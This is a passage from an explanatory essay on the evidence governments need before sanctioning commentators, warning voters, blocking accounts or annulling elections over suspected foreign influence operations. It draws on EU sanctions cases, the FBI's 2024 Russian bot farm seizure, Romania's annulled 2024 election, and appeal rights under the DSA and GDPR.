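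In her reply, Kallas wrote that every member state had supported the December listings. She said the reasons are public and backed by "ample open source evidence", which the EU gives to listed people or their lawyers on request. Listed people can then go to court. She presented the listings as a response to Russian manipulation on an "industrial scale", which she said many media figures and commentators help to carry out.

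The Council went further in its defence against Doğru. According to Butylin, it argued that it does not have to prove he has current links with the Russian government, and that supporting actions or policies attributed to Russia, even indirectly, is enough. It also argued that the presumption of innocence does not prevent sanctions because they are preventive, and that they do not directly affect press freedom because they only freeze assets and restrict entry. The claim about press freedom is hard to accept if a newspaper cannot legally employ him.

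There is a reasonable case for not demanding proof of payment. The records are in Moscow, a careful paymaster will not leave many, and a propaganda campaign needs well-known people to spread its claims. The EU's General Court accepted in 2017 that the Council could sanction Dmitry Kiselyov, a Russian television presenter, for his propaganda about Ukraine. But the Russian president had also appointed Kiselyov to run a state news agency. In *Case T-307/22*, on the EU's broadcasting bans, the court found that the Council had sufficiently justified measures against Russian state-controlled media, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law. In both cases the link to the state was easy to establish. A ruling that such measures also cover a retired Swiss colonel with a YouTube following would go considerably further.

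In 2018, officials mistook Ian Shilling, a British retiree, for part of a Russian operation. He had repeated Moscow's claims for years and used another man's photograph. On the Council's reading of the criterion, he could have been put on the sanctions list without anyone correcting that mistake, because it would no longer matter whether he was Russian, automated or paid.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the Council has better evidence about Baud than it published. In January 2026 the Swiss broadcaster RTS asked for the documents behind his listing. The Council found two versions of an "evidence pack" and refused to release either, according to the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2026). The Council said disclosure would reveal its working methods, weaken the EU's international position and harm the privacy of the people named. RTS replied that the pack should logically rest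 at least partly on public statements, and asked for a version with personal data blacked out.

Based on the public material, RTS has the better argument. If the evidence is open source, as Kallas wrote, publishing a list of Baud's broadcasts would give Russia no new information. Doğru published the evidence pack he received and said it contained only a few tweets from his own account and Red's. WSWS reports that the website NachDenkSeiten confirmed this through an EU source, but both sites are hostile to the sanctions. The published reasons for his listing went beyond his tweets and alleged close financial and organisational ties between his media company and Russian state media. Doğru denies supporting Russia. He acknowledges working for Redfish, a project financed by the Russian video agency Ruptly, and says he stopped after the war in Ukraine began.

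### Winning in court and staying on the list

No judgment had been reported in Doğru's or Baud's case by late October 2026. Doğru's case, T-429/25, was before the General Court. On 15 October he said the Council had written to him refusing to lift the sanctions, which meant at least another year on the list. Butylin could not verify the letter. Baud sued in March 2026. On 8 October the Council renewed the whole regime, which keeps him on the list until 9 October 2027.

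The renewal also changed the EU's stated reasons for listing Baud. The EU had previously accused him of supporting actions that undermined or threatened stability or security in Ukraine. It now accuses him of supporting actions that "undermine democracy and threaten" the stability or security of a third country, and no longer names Ukraine. According to Swissinfo, the specific allegations stayed the same and the EU did not explain the change. Baud can ask the court to extend his case to the renewed listing, but he has to answer a new conclusion based on the same allegations.

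The General Court dismissed Moreau's case as out of time, as Lester (2026) reports in *EU General Court finds Moreau's delisting application is out of time*, so it never considered the evidence. EU law gives people two months and ten days to challenge a listing. A short deadline gives governments certainty, but it means that the court has not decided whether calling someone a mouthpiece is enough to justify sanctions. Baud was listed on the same day as Moreau and also sued in March, but his deadline may have been different because the time usually runs from when the Council notifies the person.

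A person who wins a court case against a sanctions listing can still be sanctioned under a newer one. The General Court annulled the February 2025 listing of Mikhail Gutseriev, a Russian businessman whom the EU had accused of supporting the government of Belarus. Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026) reports that the Council had relied on a potash project that Belarus had since nationalised, a five-year-old dispute over oil, and meetings with President Lukashenko that it could not prove had happened. This was the second time the court had annulled one of his listings. But the Council had already listed him again in February 2026, on the same basis, so he stays on the list unless the Council removes him or he wins again.

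This happens because the court reviews the specific decision being challenged, while the Council renews its lists regularly. If a judgment takes longer than the renewal period, the next decision is already in force when it arrives. The EU court overturned the September 2024 and September 2025 decisions to keep Oleg Tkach, a former Russian senator, on the list, but he remained listed, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026).

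New evidence can justify relisting. In November 2026 the top court upheld the annulment of the first listing of Vladimir Plahotniuc, a Moldovan oligarch, because the Council had relied on Moldovan criminal investigations without checking whether Moldova had respected his right to effective judicial protection. But he remained listed under an April 2026 decision that added a new allegation. The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026) reports that this decision accuses him of meeting Kremlin representatives to seek help in interfering in Moldova's 2025 elections. Unlike in Gutseriev's case, the Council added an allegation that the court had not already found inadequate.

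Gutseriev's case may also matter for Doğru. The court would not let the Council presume that a past business connection had continued, and required up-to-date evidence. Doğru's past work for Redfish, taken alone, looks like the same kind of past connection. To get round this, the Council argues that his later posts are themselves support for Russia. His case will probably depend on whether speech can count as support when the Council has not shown a current link.

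### The wrong person

A government can have sound evidence against somebody and still freeze the wrong person's money. On 19 January 2021 the US Treasury listed Alessandro Bazzoni, an Italian whom it accused of helping Venezuela to evade oil sanctions. It also listed two small, unrelated Italian businesses with the same name in their titles, a restaurant company in Verona and a graphic design firm in Sardinia. The owners could easily prove the mistake by showing who they were, but their businesses remained under American sanctions for ten weeks, until the Treasury removed them from the list on 31 March.

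Companies that check customers against the lists make further mistakes. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer got a report on him from TransUnion, a credit agency, with an alert that his name was a potential match for one on the Treasury's list. The dealer would not sell to him, so his wife bought the car. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although the list often gives a date of birth that would have ruled him out. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered the kind of harm needed to claim damages in federal court.

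Name matching is a crude way to detect sanctioned people. If one listed man shares his name with nine other customers of a bank, nine of the ten matches are wrong. How easily the bank can tell them apart depends on the identifying details in the government's entry. Some entries in the Council's December 2025 decision include a full date of birth, a birthplace and a Russian taxpayer number. The entry for Ivan Timofeev, a political scientist with a common Russian name, gives his year of birth and says that he was born in the USSR.

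Influence operations make mistaken identity more likely because their operators steal real people's names and photographs. One Chinese network used photographs from Americans' LinkedIn profiles, and investigators who traced an account only as far as its profile picture might have named one of those Americans. A sanctions listing that starts from an online persona therefore needs separate proof that the person named used that persona, such as payment records in that person's name or a device found in their possession.

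### Could a classifier put someone on the list?

No sanctions listing is publicly known to rest on a classifier's flag. None of the reasons the Council published in December 2025 for listing people mentions one. The closest is its reference to Panchenko's "inauthentic activity" on X, but the Council did not say who had detected the activity or how, and it was a small part of the case against her. The evidence packs and the classified parts of American files are mostly closed, so they could still contain a flag.

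A flag is more likely to reach a sanctions listing through someone else's report. The Council based its claims about Dougan partly on reports from unnamed "independent investigative sources". Companies that track influence operations often start with detection software, and a minister reading their conclusions might not know which rest on payments or leaked orders and which rest on accounts that posted in similar ways. Under the Plahotniuc judgment, the Council must check how Moldova treated him before relying on its criminal investigations. No court has decided whether the Council must also check a company's detection methods, although an untested flag can be at least as unreliable as an unfair investigation.

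Suppose the Council listed the consultant in the gas-terminal town because software had flagged his accounts as Russian-run, and only 15 per cent of such flags were correct. If he denied it and sued, *Kadi II* would require the Council to support its claim. The flag would be a solid enough factual basis only for further inquiry, so the Council would need to find the contract, the payments or the instructions showing that the accounts were Russian-run.

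American judges would probably also reject a file that contained only that flag. The greater danger is that OFAC combines the flag with a few press reports that repeat it, making one doubtful finding look like several. If the detector's error rate were classified, the consultant could not point this out, and an unclassified summary would help him only if it included the error rate.

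## What must a government show before it warns voters, blocks accounts or annuls an election?

Sanctions target named people and companies, but a government can also act against a suspected influence operation without naming anyone. It can tip off a platform, warn voters, seize the equipment behind the accounts, order platforms to block them or even cancel the vote. More serious actions do not always require officials to show more evidence.

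| Action | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Tip to a platform (United States) | Any official | Nothing, as long as the tip carries no threat |
| Public warning (Canada) | Senior officials and one outsider | A threat to a free and fair election |
| Search or seizure (United States) | A judge | Probable cause to suspect a crime |
| Blocking order (Singapore) | A minister | Suspicion of a foreign hand, and the public interest |
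| Annulment (Romania) | The Constitutional Court | By statute, fraud that could change who wins or reaches the run-off |

### Tips to platforms

American officials can tell a platform about any account they suspect, however thin their evidence. But in May 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that the constitution bars officials from using threats to make private companies punish or suppress speech the officials dislike. Officials may still try to persuade the companies.

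Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state who speaks of "censorship-by-proxy", argues that the State Department got round this limit by using researchers as go-betweens. She is referring to 15 tips that its Global Engagement Center sent to the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. DiResta replies that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media, that the researchers thought only nine worth raising, and that platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent. The Center's tips were equivalent to about 2 per cent of the 639 cases the partnership logged in that election.

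Her figures are a good answer to the charge for those 15 tips, but they are little help in judging what the government sent to platforms directly, such as the Center's list of more than 5,000 supposed Chinese accounts, many of which were genuine. A platform might also treat a polite tip as an order if the sender's government can regulate it. Twitter's public rejection of that list is good evidence that it felt free to refuse, at least in that case.

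The courts have never settled whether such contacts between officials and platforms amounted to censorship. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued in 2022, mainly over posts about Covid-19 and elections, and a district judge ordered many federal agencies to stop pressing platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the order 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not trace a particular restriction on their posts to a particular official's contact with a platform. Platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had started before officials contacted them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that White House pressure on Facebook had plainly violated the constitution.

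This makes it very hard for a wrongly flagged person to sue, because they have to connect the loss of their account to a confidential tip that they usually do not know about.

In March 2026 the Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden*. According to Particle News, the settlement bars the Surgeon General's office and two other agencies for ten years from threatening or directing five platforms to suppress protected speech. It covers only the plaintiffs' accounts, and the agencies may still share information with platforms if they attach no threat. Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, and his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) presented the settlement as concluding that the government had censored Americans. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent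 Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, correctly points out that it contains no judicial finding and no admission. Both sides already agreed on the history, and the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana begins with President Trump's statement that his predecessor's administration had censored Americans.

Officials have since withdrawn much further than the settlement requires. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence moved much of its foreign influence centre's work elsewhere, citing constitutional concerns about coordinating with social media companies. Withdrawing protects people from bad tips, but it may also keep a platform from hearing about a payment or an order that only an intelligence service has seen.

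### Warning the public

A warning issued during a campaign can hurt a candidate, and officials cannot easily take it back. In 2019 Canada set up the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, under which five senior civil servants decided whether to tell the public about interference once a campaign had begun. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) explain that one incident, or several together, could meet the threshold for a warning.

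In 2021 the panel considered posts that misrepresented a bill by Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament near Vancouver, to create a register of foreign agents. The posts spread through private groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and through outlets with ties to Beijing. According to Medicine Hat News (2024), Marta Morgan, one of the five panel members, said they had tried to establish whether the posts were spreading organically or through a state-sponsored actor. The panel issued no warning, and Chiu lost his seat.

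A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue later examined the episode. In May 2024 she said that disinformation might have decided one riding (constituency), and added, "But I cannot say for sure," CJME reported. Votes are secret, so nobody could connect the posts to any particular ballot. Bronskill's *Review finds no case for formal probe of Beijing’s activities* reports that the agency that enforces election law had also reviewed the case and found too little evidence to open a formal investigation.

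In the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report*, published in January 2025, Hogue found no evidence that a foreign actor had changed the overall result of any election, and only a small number of ridings where interference might have had some effect. She called the protocol's threshold "very high". It suited a threat to the whole election but left the panel little it could do about a threat to one riding. She recommended that the government consider giving the panel milder options, publish the factors it weighs and add a member from outside government.

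The Canadian government has adopted much of this. Its *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections* provides for an outside member, appointed after consulting the parties, and lists other steps, such as informing a candidate or contacting a platform. The threshold for an announcement is still high, so that the panel does not itself obstruct open debate. The members weigh how far the incident undermines a free and fair election, how far it could damage trust in the result, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. They decide by consensus, give every party leader in parliament the same briefing before an announcement, and publish a report after the election.

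The directive does not say how much confidence is enough. Lawyers for Michael Chong, a Conservative member of parliament, had complained to the inquiry that the old panel had no agreed standard of proof, and that its members disagreed about whether the threshold applied to one riding or the whole country (Chong (2024)). The change to milder measures matters more in practice. During the 2025 campaign, the government's election task force said publicly that a popular WeChat news account, which intelligence linked to a Communist Party commission, had spread coordinated posts about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and it could do so without the panel first declaring the election under threat.

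In Chiu's case, the panel focused on whether a state was behind the posts. Voters reading them mainly needed to know what his bill contained. Officials could have corrected the posts' claims about the bill without attributing them to anyone, but that would have meant defending one party's candidate in the middle of a campaign. An independent body or the newspapers could do it with less risk.

### Search and seizure under a warrant

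The July 2024 action against a Russian network on X is the best example of a government testing its evidence before it acts. To search 968 accounts and take over two internet domains, FBI agents had to persuade a judge in Arizona that there was probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. That standard is lower than the balance of probabilities, and the judge hears only the government's side, but an agent has to swear to the facts in an affidavit.

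Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* sets out the chain of evidence. An unnamed US agency had told the FBI that an employee of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had proposed a bot farm, a second had built it, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had later recruited both to a private intelligence organisation. The FBI then checked the tip:

1. X supplied the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, and many used little-known domains.
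2. A provider in Arizona had sold the domains to a person who did not exist, connecting through a VPN in Lithuania.
3. A Google account associated with the domains had been created from a Russian internet address.
4. That account's recovery email led to a second address, and the second led to a third, which dated from 2015.
5. The third address listed the phone number of one of the two RT employees.

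This is far better evidence than similar posting. Only someone who controls a private domain can create email addresses on it, so a genuine resident of Minneapolis is very unlikely to have registered with one by accident. A phone number attached to an address from 2015 is also hard to fake, because a forger would have had to plan years ahead.

The chain of evidence ends with an RT employee, however. The claims about the FSB and the Kremlin's approval rested mainly on the unnamed agency's tip. They mattered to the legal case because, according to the Justice Department, the crime was the FSB's use of American domains, in breach of the law behind US economic sanctions, and money laundering in paying for them, not lying about one's identity on X. A judge could accept the tip at this stage because the FBI had confirmed part of it, but a jury would have needed much more evidence.

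CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reports that the judge issued the warrants on 27 June and that the company that had sold the domains had to redirect them to FBI servers. This stopped the operators from receiving the emails they needed to pass X's checks. The government seized the domains but only searched the accounts. One account quoted in the affidavit had 23 followers. X had already removed many of the accounts, and it suspended the rest under its own rules.

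### Blocking by ministerial order

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, passed in October 2021, lets the home affairs minister order a platform to block accounts in Singapore without a judge's approval. He can do so if he "suspects or has reason to believe" that someone is communicating online on behalf of a foreign principal, and considers an order in the public interest. A foreign principal can be a government, a company or a private individual, so the minister does not have to show that a state is involved.

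Suspicion is a much weaker test than a court would apply. Even a detector whose flags are right 15 per cent of the time gives a minister reason to suspect a network. Anyone affected can appeal to a three-person tribunal chaired by a Supreme Court judge, but its decision is final. The ordinary courts can consider only whether the government followed the correct procedure, not whether the minister was right. The government argued that it has to act quickly and that evidence of foreign interference often comes from intelligence it cannot reveal in open court. Both points are reasonable, but secrecy also makes an outside check useful, because nobody else can see the evidence.

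The minister first used the power against a network in July 2024, when he ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block 95 accounts for users in Singapore. The ministry linked the accounts to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman who had himself been the target of Chinese campaigns, and said they had posted more than 120 videos about Singapore's change of prime minister. The ministry may well have been right, but its public statement described the posts and the pattern of posting without giving any technical evidence that an outsider could check.

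### What Romania knew on 6 December 2024

Călin Georgescu, an independent who had little chance according to most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 per cent of the vote. Elena Lasconi came second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. The run-off was due on 8 December.

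On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the interior ministry and the state telecommunications service. They contained four main claims about the campaign.

- About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November.
- One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.
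- A marketing platform had paid influencers to describe the ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos pointed viewers to Georgescu. One note likened this to a Russian campaign in Ukraine.
- Attackers had made more than 85,000 attempts to get into the election's computer systems.

The domestic service suggested that a "state actor" had coordinated the accounts, but did not name the state. The foreign service described Russia's hostility to Romania and its usual methods. Under the framework that investigators use for attribution, this evidence was behavioural and contextual. The only technical evidence was the payments, which led to a Romanian. The notes contained no order, contract or payment from Moscow. Gabriel Elefteriu, of the think tank Council on Geostrategy, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the notes offered "no concrete evidence of Russian interference".

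Two days later, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. The judges acted on their own initiative, not on a candidate's application. They held that opaque use of digital technology, in breach of electoral law, had misled voters and made the contest between candidates unequal, and that undeclared money had paid for promotion. They did not find that Russia had run the campaign.

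### What emerged later

TikTok described the activity differently from the intelligence service. On 3 December it told the European Parliament that it had removed a network of 78 accounts that supported Georgescu and had 1,781 followers in total. Later that month it reported removing 27,217 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had used to promote Georgescu and AUR, a far-right party. That number is close to the intelligence service's 25,000, but TikTok did not say they were the same accounts. According to documents that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2026, TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. This can be true even though TikTok removed the 27,217 accounts, because people outside a campaign can buy fake engagement for its candidate.

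On 20 December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which Iohannis had once led and which was part of the government. The party had hired a communications agency, and denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. The campaign's resemblance to the Ukrainian case had misleadingly suggested a Russian operation, although someone may still have hijacked it with comments.

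The $381,000 came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman. Police detained him in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters, and prosecutors said he had paid TikTok users well over $800,000. In September 2025 the prosecutor general described a long-running online campaign involving companies that he linked to Russia. This claim is more specific than anything in the declassified notes, but no court has yet tested it.

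| Question | On 6 December 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone pay for promotion that the candidate had not declared? | Strong signs | Stronger, from two Romanian sources of money |
| Were there fake accounts? | The intelligence service counted 25,000 | TikTok removed 27,217, run through a commercial seller |
| Did Russia direct the campaign? | Motive and resemblance | Prosecutors allege companies with Russian links; one supposed resemblance had a Romanian customer |

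Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, now draws the same distinction. On 27 November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the election because of the campaign's opaque funding and promotion and the misuse of social media, not because of Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Within hours he clarified that he was speaking strictly about the law, and that Russia might still have tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*).

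### Testing the annulment

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, published its conditions for cancelling elections on 27 January 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025), it declined to examine the facts of the Romanian case. Romania Insider judged in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* that the Romanian court had breached most of the principles, but this was the news site's own conclusion.

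The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) accepts that a court may cancel an election over online campaigning or foreign money, but only as a last resort. The irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome, and the court must establish the facts and explain its reasoning. The people affected must be able to give their views and evidence. A court should act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly regulates. It should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because nobody could verify the decision.

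The Romanian court fell furthest short on the hearing when it annulled the election. It gave Georgescu no chance to question the intelligence notes, TikTok no chance to explain what it had found, and the marketing platform no chance to name its customer. The customer's identity came out within two weeks. The notes were no longer classified, so the court arguably met the letter of the rule about intelligence, but the records behind them stayed closed, and outsiders could not verify the notes either.

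The legal basis was also weak. Romania's election statute lets a candidate or party seek annulment within three days of the vote, for fraud that could change who wins or who reaches the run-off. The court had already confirmed the result, so it relied instead on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, a general duty that does not clearly regulate annulment.

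Whether the irregularities may have affected the outcome depends on the outcome in question. To keep Georgescu out of the run-off, about 350,000 of his voters, one in six, would have had to choose differently. The court did not estimate how many votes the promotion had moved. But only 2,740 votes separated Lasconi in second place from Ciolacu in third, so promotion that took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi could have decided whom Georgescu would face. With a margin that small, almost any breach of the rules may have affected the outcome, so this test is a poor safeguard unless the court also requires proof that the breach was large.

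The best argument for the judges is that they had two days to act, and a president elected on the 8th would have been much harder to remove. Georgescu's declaration of zero spending was public, his promotion was plainly not free, and a rerun would let the voters decide again. Those facts justified stopping the run-off while someone investigated, but they did not yet justify cancelling 9 million votes. If the court had found a legal basis for postponing the run-off, a delay of a few weeks would have allowed a hearing and brought out the National Liberal Party's role.

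The later evidence supports the court's finding about money better than the notes did, though part of that money came from a rival party rather than Georgescu's side. It does not support the popular claim that a court cancelled an election because Russia had run a candidate's campaign. Voters who were told this have reason to feel misled.

The rerun did not fully repair the damage either. In March 2025 the election bureau refused Georgescu's candidacy, citing the annulment, and the Constitutional Court agreed, so findings he had never had a chance to contest also kept him off the next ballot.

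### The cases since

Georgescu found no court that would examine the evidence. Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025) reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused his request for an injunction. The court later declared his complaint inadmissible, largely because the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers choosing a legislature, not a president like Romania's. In April 2025 an appeal court in Ploiești set the annulment aside, but the High Court reversed that ruling the next day.

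The charges against Georgescu would not settle who ran the TikTok campaign. His trial, with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, opened on 9 September 2026. According to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026), prosecutors allege that after the annulment the two men planned to turn protests in Bucharest violent. In November, prosecutors also indicted Georgescu for fraud over a group that investigators say he led until October 2023 (Teraz.sk's *V Rumunsku obžalovali exkandidáta na prezidenta Georgescua z podvodu* (2026)). A conviction in either case would not show whether the court had enough evidence to annul the election on 6 December 2024.

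Năstase (2026), in *Prosecutor General's Office opens "in rem" criminal case*, reports that prosecutors also opened a case on the annulment itself in July 2026, after 600 complaints. "In rem" means that they are investigating the events and have not named a suspect. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over how it had handled the risks to the election. Opening a case is not a finding that TikTok broke the law, and the company's duties under EU law are a separate matter from who was behind the accounts.

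AUR, which has an obvious interest in the dispute because its leader George Simion lost the rerun to Dan, published its own 432-page report on the annulment in November 2026 (Coșlea 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Dan had promised an official account about a year and a half earlier. *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan* (Popescu and Vochin 2026) reports that this account will cover two decades of Russian hybrid actions against Romania and Europe as well as the 2024 election. The longer history can show that Russia had a motive and a record of such actions, but the notes of December 2024 already described both. On the election itself, Romanians still need the payment records, the list of accounts and an explanation of how the intelligence service counted 25,000 of them.

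## What must flagged people be told, and how can they appeal?

Georgescu lost his place in a run-off before he could question the evidence against him. Courts have long had to decide how much of a hearing the state owes people before it takes something from them, and whether a hearing afterwards is enough.

The usual American test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government stopped without a hearing. The judges weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, he could have a hearing after the payments stopped, where he could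 review the evidence and add his own, and he would get all the missed money if he won.

A government can repay missed benefits. But if a platform suspends the chair of the residents' association on the Monday before the town council votes on the gas terminal, and restores her account a fortnight later, she can't get back the chance to post before the vote. The other factors also favour asking her early. If the platform has only a flag, and 15 per cent of such flags are right, the risk of error is very high. She could probably settle the matter by forwarding her newsletter, and the platform would only have to send one email to ask. Warning a real operator is risky, because he could delete evidence or tell his followers where to find him next. A platform can limit that risk by freezing the account while it waits for an answer.

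The test works less well when software repeats a mistake many times. Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that it is bad at weighing the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic against the benefit of correcting wrong decisions, which adds up case by case. Suppose it costs €100,000 to find out why a detector keeps flagging residents' associations, and each wrongful suspension does €500 of harm. A court looking at one member's case would find the inquiry far too expensive, although preventing 200 wrongful suspensions would cover its cost.

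Citron also warned that a hearing is worth little if people don't know what they have to answer, or if the hearing officer assumes the computer can't be wrong. The Living Library, a site that collects research on governance, gives the US "no-fly" list as an example of a system that officials designed and used in secret. It adds that other systems kept no audit trail, so nobody could review the facts behind a decision.

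Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to contest decisions made by AI, modelled on due process. They want this right in addition to the rules on testing and oversight that dominate American proposals. Flagged accounts require both. An audit can reveal that a detector is wrong one time in ten, but a resident who was wrongly flagged still needs an appeal to get her account back.

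One objection to a right to appeal to a human is that, as Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* points out, adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That is a good reason not to have employees second-guess a score when the score is all they have. The objection is weaker when the person appealing provides something the software never had, such as the newsletter.

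### Rights against a private company

The US constitution's guarantees of due process and free speech bind governments, so they generally give people no rights against a platform. In 2018, Facebook removed the page of a Russian outlet, the Federal Agency of News, along with pages linked to the Internet Research Agency. The outlet sued in California, and the court dismissed the case. The judge held that Facebook was not acting as the government, and that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most suits over what they publish or remove, barred most of the other claims.

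Contract law gives users more protection in some countries. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that parts of Facebook's terms were invalid because the company had not committed to telling users before it blocked their accounts, giving a reason and letting them respond. In the United States, terms of service usually give companies broad powers to close accounts, and Section 230 often protects the companies from liability as well.

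Bellovin notes in *Contestability* that legislatures can also create new rights by statute. The EU has done so with its Digital Services Act (DSA). In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) calls the DSA "due process regulation for companies".

### One suspended account in the EU

Suppose the gas-terminal town is in the EU. On 1 March a large platform suspends 90 accounts as an inauthentic network, and one of them belongs to Ana, a member of the residents' association.

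Under Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the platform must send her a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day the suspension starts. It has to explain:

- what it has done, where and for how long;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own investigation;
- whether it used automated means to detect the material or take the decision;
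- the term she broke, and why it thinks she broke it;
- how she can challenge the decision.

The explanation must be as precise as is reasonably possible, and good enough for Ana to use those routes of appeal. Government tips fall into a gap, because the duty to mention a notice refers to formal notices about illegal content. If an official emails the platform to say that some accounts break the platform's rules, the platform could arguably describe what follows as its own investigation, and Ana would not learn about the email.

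Next, Ana can complain to the platform. Article 20 gives her at least six months to do so, and the platform cannot charge her. The platform must reverse its decision if her complaint shows that her conduct did not warrant the suspension. It cannot decide her complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The article requires the platform to be "timely" but sets no specific deadline.

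Under Article 21, Ana can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, at little or no cost. The platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses if she wins, and she owes the platform nothing if she loses, unless she plainly acted in bad faith. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and its decision does not bind the platform. She can also go to court at any stage.

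The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also generally bans exclusively automated decisions about people, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent, as AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, explains. The ban covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X's automated limits on the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, met this threshold. A token human signature might not exempt a decision from the ban. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag that investigators nearly always follow could count as the decision.

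The most useful ruling for Ana also concerned credit. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her score was in fact good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough.

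For Ana, that could mean being told that the software would not have flagged her if she had posted ten minutes later, which would also be useful to an operator. Under the court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The platform would have to show its evidence, including the other 89 accounts, to the regulator or court even if it could not show Ana.

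These data-protection rights could shrink, because the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change to that part of the law.

### Whether network takedowns are covered

Article 17 applies when a platform restricts someone because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks its terms. Husovec argues that "content" in the DSA is shorthand for users' content or behaviour, because its drafters clearly meant to cover both. The wording of Article 20 supports him, since it tells platforms to reverse a decision when the complainant's "conduct" did not warrant it. Under a narrower reading, a company could argue that it removes a coordinated network for what its operators do, whatever they post, and therefore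 owes nobody a statement of reasons. People accused of coordination, a more serious offence than a bad post, could then lose every right in the previous section.

Platforms don't have to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This exception probably applies to some networks and could cover a seller of fake likes, but it would not cover a residents' association or most political campaigns.

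The rules on complaints and outside bodies apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public. An AI company that offers private accounts, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, doesn't obviously fit that definition. Someone OpenAI wrongly bans as part of an influence operation may therefore have to rely on data-protection law and the courts.

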